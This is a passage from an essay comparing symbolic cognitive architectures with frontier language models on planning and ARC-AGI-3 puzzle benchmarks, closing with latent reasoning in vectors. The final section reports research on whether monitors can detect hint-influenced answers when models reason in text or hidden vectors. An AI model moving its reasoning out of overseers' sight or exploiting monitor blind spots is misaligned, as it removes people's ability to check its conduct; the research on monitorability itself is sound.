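Cynthia Rudin urged people to avoid black-box models in high-stakes decisions and denied that doing so usually reduces accuracy. Her best-known example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again within two years. It consists of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences, and is about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts have used. Rudin argued that when the data are structured and the features mean something to people, complex and simple models often perform about equally well.

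That condition limits what her evidence can show about agents. A row in a table of court records contains "age: 22" and "previous offences: 3", so somebody has already turned the world into meaningful features. The symbolic travel assistant had the same advantage because its timetable was clean, but an agent that starts from a photograph does not. Rudin did discuss an image classifier that explains its output by comparing parts of a picture with stored examples, but it sorted pictures into categories and did not act.

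Agents also make sequences of decisions, in which one mistake can change the problems that follow. A robot that turns down the wrong corridor has to continue from there, whereas a wrong prediction about one defendant doesn't affect the next defendant's case. Tests of planning are therefore better evidence than court records of how explicit structure affects an agent's capability.

### The record in late 2026

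Symbolic architectures have run useful systems in narrow fields, such as XCON for computer orders and TacAir-Soar for simulated missions. Langley counts learning skills from experience among the architectures' clear successes. They have also controlled robots since Robo-Soar in 1991, although Langley notes that the builders of such robots added modules arguably outside the core theory.

He also describes a task the architectures had barely attempted by 2017, inferring what people in a story believe and want. In his example, a man who wants a raise tells his boss that he knows where she goes when she tells her husband she's working late. A reader recognises blackmail at once by filling in the man's beliefs and wants, and today's chatbots routinely explain stories like this. Traditional architectures could store those facts but would have difficulty inferring them, because a rule applies only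 when all its conditions match.

Frontier models have gone much further in mathematics and software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding problem about networks of points and lines, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser.

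The record on long tasks is strong but less complete. GPT-5.6 Sol has finished the game Pokémon FireRed. NetHack, a dungeon game that can take tens of thousands of actions to win, is harder. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best NetHack score of 40.8% when an agent could learn from up to five attempts. The score is based on how often human players who get as far as the agent did go on to win.

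Many of these figures come from the companies that sell the models. However, no Soar or ACT-R program appears to have produced a comparable result in any of these areas, and the difference is far too large for exaggeration to explain. Relying on hand-written symbolic knowledge severely limits general ability.

### Planning without help

Planning is the area where symbolic programs have competed longest and most successfully with language models. In *PlanBench* (2022), a set of tests built largely around stacking blocks, GPT-4 failed most of the block-stacking problems. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 97.8% of 600 such problems, but 37.3% when the researchers replaced the meaningful names with random ones. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) compared o1-preview on the renamed problems with Fast Downward, a conventional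 planner, which solved all 600. Fast Downward took about a quarter of a second per problem, and o1-preview took nearly two minutes.

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. They generated 360 new problems of eight kinds and gave them to models that had no tools. PlanBench problems have at most five blocks, while the new ones had up to 477, and some solutions exceeded 1,000 steps. A separate program checked every plan.

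The best language models can now plan. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 problems, while the best conventional planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234. GPT-3.5 had solved none. When the names in the problems were replaced with random ones, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231. It often identified the kind of puzzle despite the random names, which could have let it draw on similar problems from its training. But across the four kinds it never identified, it solved only seven fewer problems than it had with the original names.

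The same results are also quite favourable to explicit structure. When a problem arrives in a formal language, a symbolic planner comes within about three percentage points of a frontier model, usually in seconds on a single processor core, whereas the models need clusters of specialised chips. The planners were limited to 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory, so they might have solved more problems with resources closer to the models'. They are also still well ahead of the models at finding the shortest plan. This is the closest parallel to Rudin's court records, because readable methods lose little once someone has supplied meaningful symbols.

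Gemini's plans also came without a guarantee. It failed on 115 problems, and without the checking program, a user could not have reliably told the failures from the successes.

### Planning with help

La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025; *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*) used language models to translate problems described in ordinary language into a formal language, then passed the result to a conventional planner. If a checker found faults, the models had up to four rounds to revise the translation. In LLM-Modulo, by contrast, the model proposes plans and critics reject the bad ones. The table shows average success on four kinds of PlanBench problem.

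| Model | Alone | With an external planner |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 74.7% | 89.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 76.6% | 91.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.8% | 97.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.6% | 97.8% |

The planner helped three of the four models a great deal but barely helped Gemini 3 Flash, which had almost no room to improve. GPT-5.4's score without the planner is puzzling because its predecessor, GPT-5, did well on the harder problems that Corrêa and colleagues set. Settings such as the amount of reasoning allowed may explain part of the gap. A language model judged whether the final plans were correct, a method that La Malfa and colleagues themselves call brittle.

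On everyday scheduling problems, such as finding a time for a meeting, the planner made little difference to GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3 Flash, but it raised GPT-5 mini's average from 38.0% to 51.5%. An external planner therefore adds capability to weaker models but may not add any to the strongest ones. The remaining reasons to use one are cost, guarantees and a plan people can check.

### Structure that helps an agent learn a game

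In planning tests the rules are given. ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games, tests whether an agent can discover them. The agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells, receives no instructions and has to work out what its actions do and what counts as winning. Its score on a level depends on how many actions it needs. If people typically need h actions and the agent needs a, it scores

min((h/a)², 1.15)

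An agent that finishes a level in 40 actions when people need 20 scores only 25%.

*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) tested which kinds of structure help. Every agent could write and run code. One version had to keep a written description of how the game worked. Another also had to maintain a program that simulated the game. A third was repeatedly told to simplify that program, and a fourth also had to check it by replaying past actions and comparing the predicted grids with the real ones. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games, with each model at two levels of reasoning effort.

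| Model and effort | Description | Program | Program, simplified | Program, simplified and checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2 | 33.5 | 30.6 | 39.2 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7 | 44.7 | 53.1 | 53.7 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9 | 51.2 | 58.4 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5 | 69.7 | 73.1 | 74.8 |

Requiring a program lowered the score in three of the four rows. The version with checking always scored highest, beating the plain description by 2 to 13 points, but it used far more resources. Moving from the weakest setting to the strongest raised the plain description's score by 38 points. Each agent played each game once, so the small differences may be chance.

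In a follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the version with only a written description completed every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline, so the prescribed program was no longer needed to finish the games. Observers can still inspect such a program, but it may be wrong about situations the agent hasn't met, even if it reproduces every past grid.

A simpler kind of structure helped more consistently. Fox and colleagues gave coding agents a log that they could search with code, containing every action, the resulting grid and a summary of the agent's plan. Average scores rose by 16 to 21 points, depending on the model. The log resembles the trace that advocates of cognitive architectures want, so here a readable record improved performance. But it mainly records what happened in the game and, apart from the short plan summaries, doesn't include the reasoning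 behind each action.

### One model, two scores

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, reports the largest effect of surrounding software. The foundation tested Astra in September 2026 on games it doesn't publish. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, the software that connects any company's model to the games. With a harness that used OpenAI's own methods for managing context, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost less. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% should be compared with Astra's 62.7%, since both scores come from the standard harness.

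The harnesses differ in what the model retains between moves. Under the standard one, Astra selects which notes to carry forward, and people can read them. The other harness preserves Astra's private reasoning in a form ARC Prize can't see, and condenses long conversations instead of dropping old material. OpenAI had said in July that without these two features, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every move because it had lost its earlier reasoning. Turning both on raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

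These results show that a model's score can depend heavily on the software around it, but they don't establish whether readable or hidden reasoning works better. Astra's score rose by 37 points when its memory included material that people couldn't read, but the second harness also preserved more information. Astra still scored 96.7% with that harness when reasoning effort was set to "none", which suggests that remembering the game mattered more than long private deliberation. To isolate the effect of readability, researchers would have to give a model the same information as text in one condition and in hidden form in the other.

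Astra's visible notes were less readable than a Soar trace. One reads "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1". A person can follow the plan after learning that 8 and 10 are colours, but Astra made up the notation as it went along.

In a separate test with the log designed by Fox and colleagues, Astra also wrote its own tools. For a maze with guards, it built a program to find routes, others to handle combat and moving patrols, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. Together, these tools include some parts of a cognitive architecture, such as a world model and a planner, and an engineer can read the code. Sutton would presumably approve, since the model discovered this structure without a designer. But the structure differs from game to game, so an observer can't know in advance where to look for the goal.

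ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. Its games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most settings where a robot or an assistant has to act.

### Reasoning in vectors

Developers may abandon written reasoning to gain efficiency. A model that writes a chain of thought must turn its internal state into tokens one at a time, often thousands of them. In latent reasoning, the model instead feeds the vector from its final layer back in as its next input and writes words only for its answer.

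*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes written reasoning as a lossy compression of the underlying computation. A token from a vocabulary of V words can carry at most log₂V bits, which is 17 bits when V is 131,072. A vector with d entries, each holding B useful bits, can carry up to d × B bits. With hypothetical values of d = 2,000 and B = 2, that is 4,000 bits, though a model may use little of this capacity. *The Latent Space* (2026), a survey, adds that a vector can represent several lines of reasoning at once, and calls written reasoning interpretable but often redundant.

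A commercial example appeared in August 2026. Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning* reports that BDH-CQ, a small model from Pathway, solved almost 30% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, an older benchmark in the same series. A light version of GPT-5.6 did slightly better at about 11 times the cost. BDH-CQ improves its answer by repeating a loop over vectors, and extra loops take more time but no more memory. The result shows that the method can be cheap, but many models score far higher on this benchmark. Pathway plans to build a version about 4,000 times larger.

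*Thinking Without Words* (2026) suggests that models can become as efficient by reasoning in discrete tokens as by reasoning in vectors. But these tokens need not be words that people understand, so a transcript of them might explain no more than a list of numbers.

*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared small models, with about a billion parameters, that reasoned in text, in vectors or not at all. On school mathematics, the model that reasoned in text got 61.9% right, two that reasoned in vectors got about 56%, and one that answered immediately got 25.5%. On common-sense questions, the model that reasoned in text did worst, with 62.9%, and the one that answered immediately did best, with 68.3%.

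The researchers then trained the models to rely on hints in the prompt, and tested whether monitors could detect when a hint had changed an answer. The model's written reasoning was very useful to a monitor on mathematics questions, because it often didn't lead to the answer the model gave. It helped less on common-sense questions, since many arguments can support the same answer. The most consistent monitor was a small classifier that used the model's internal activity as it produced the answer, and it worked whether the model reasoned in text or vectors. The kind of task and the monitor's access to the model's internals affected detection more than the form of the reasoning did.

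That is encouraging for anyone who fears that latent reasoning would end all oversight, but the test covered only one behaviour in very small models with short chains of reasoning. The classifier detects only what its builders trained it to detect, so it can flag that a hint probably changed the answer but can't list the options the model considered or explain why the model rejected one. Building it required access to the model's internals and many labelled examples, which a customer who uses a model through a company's website doesn't have.
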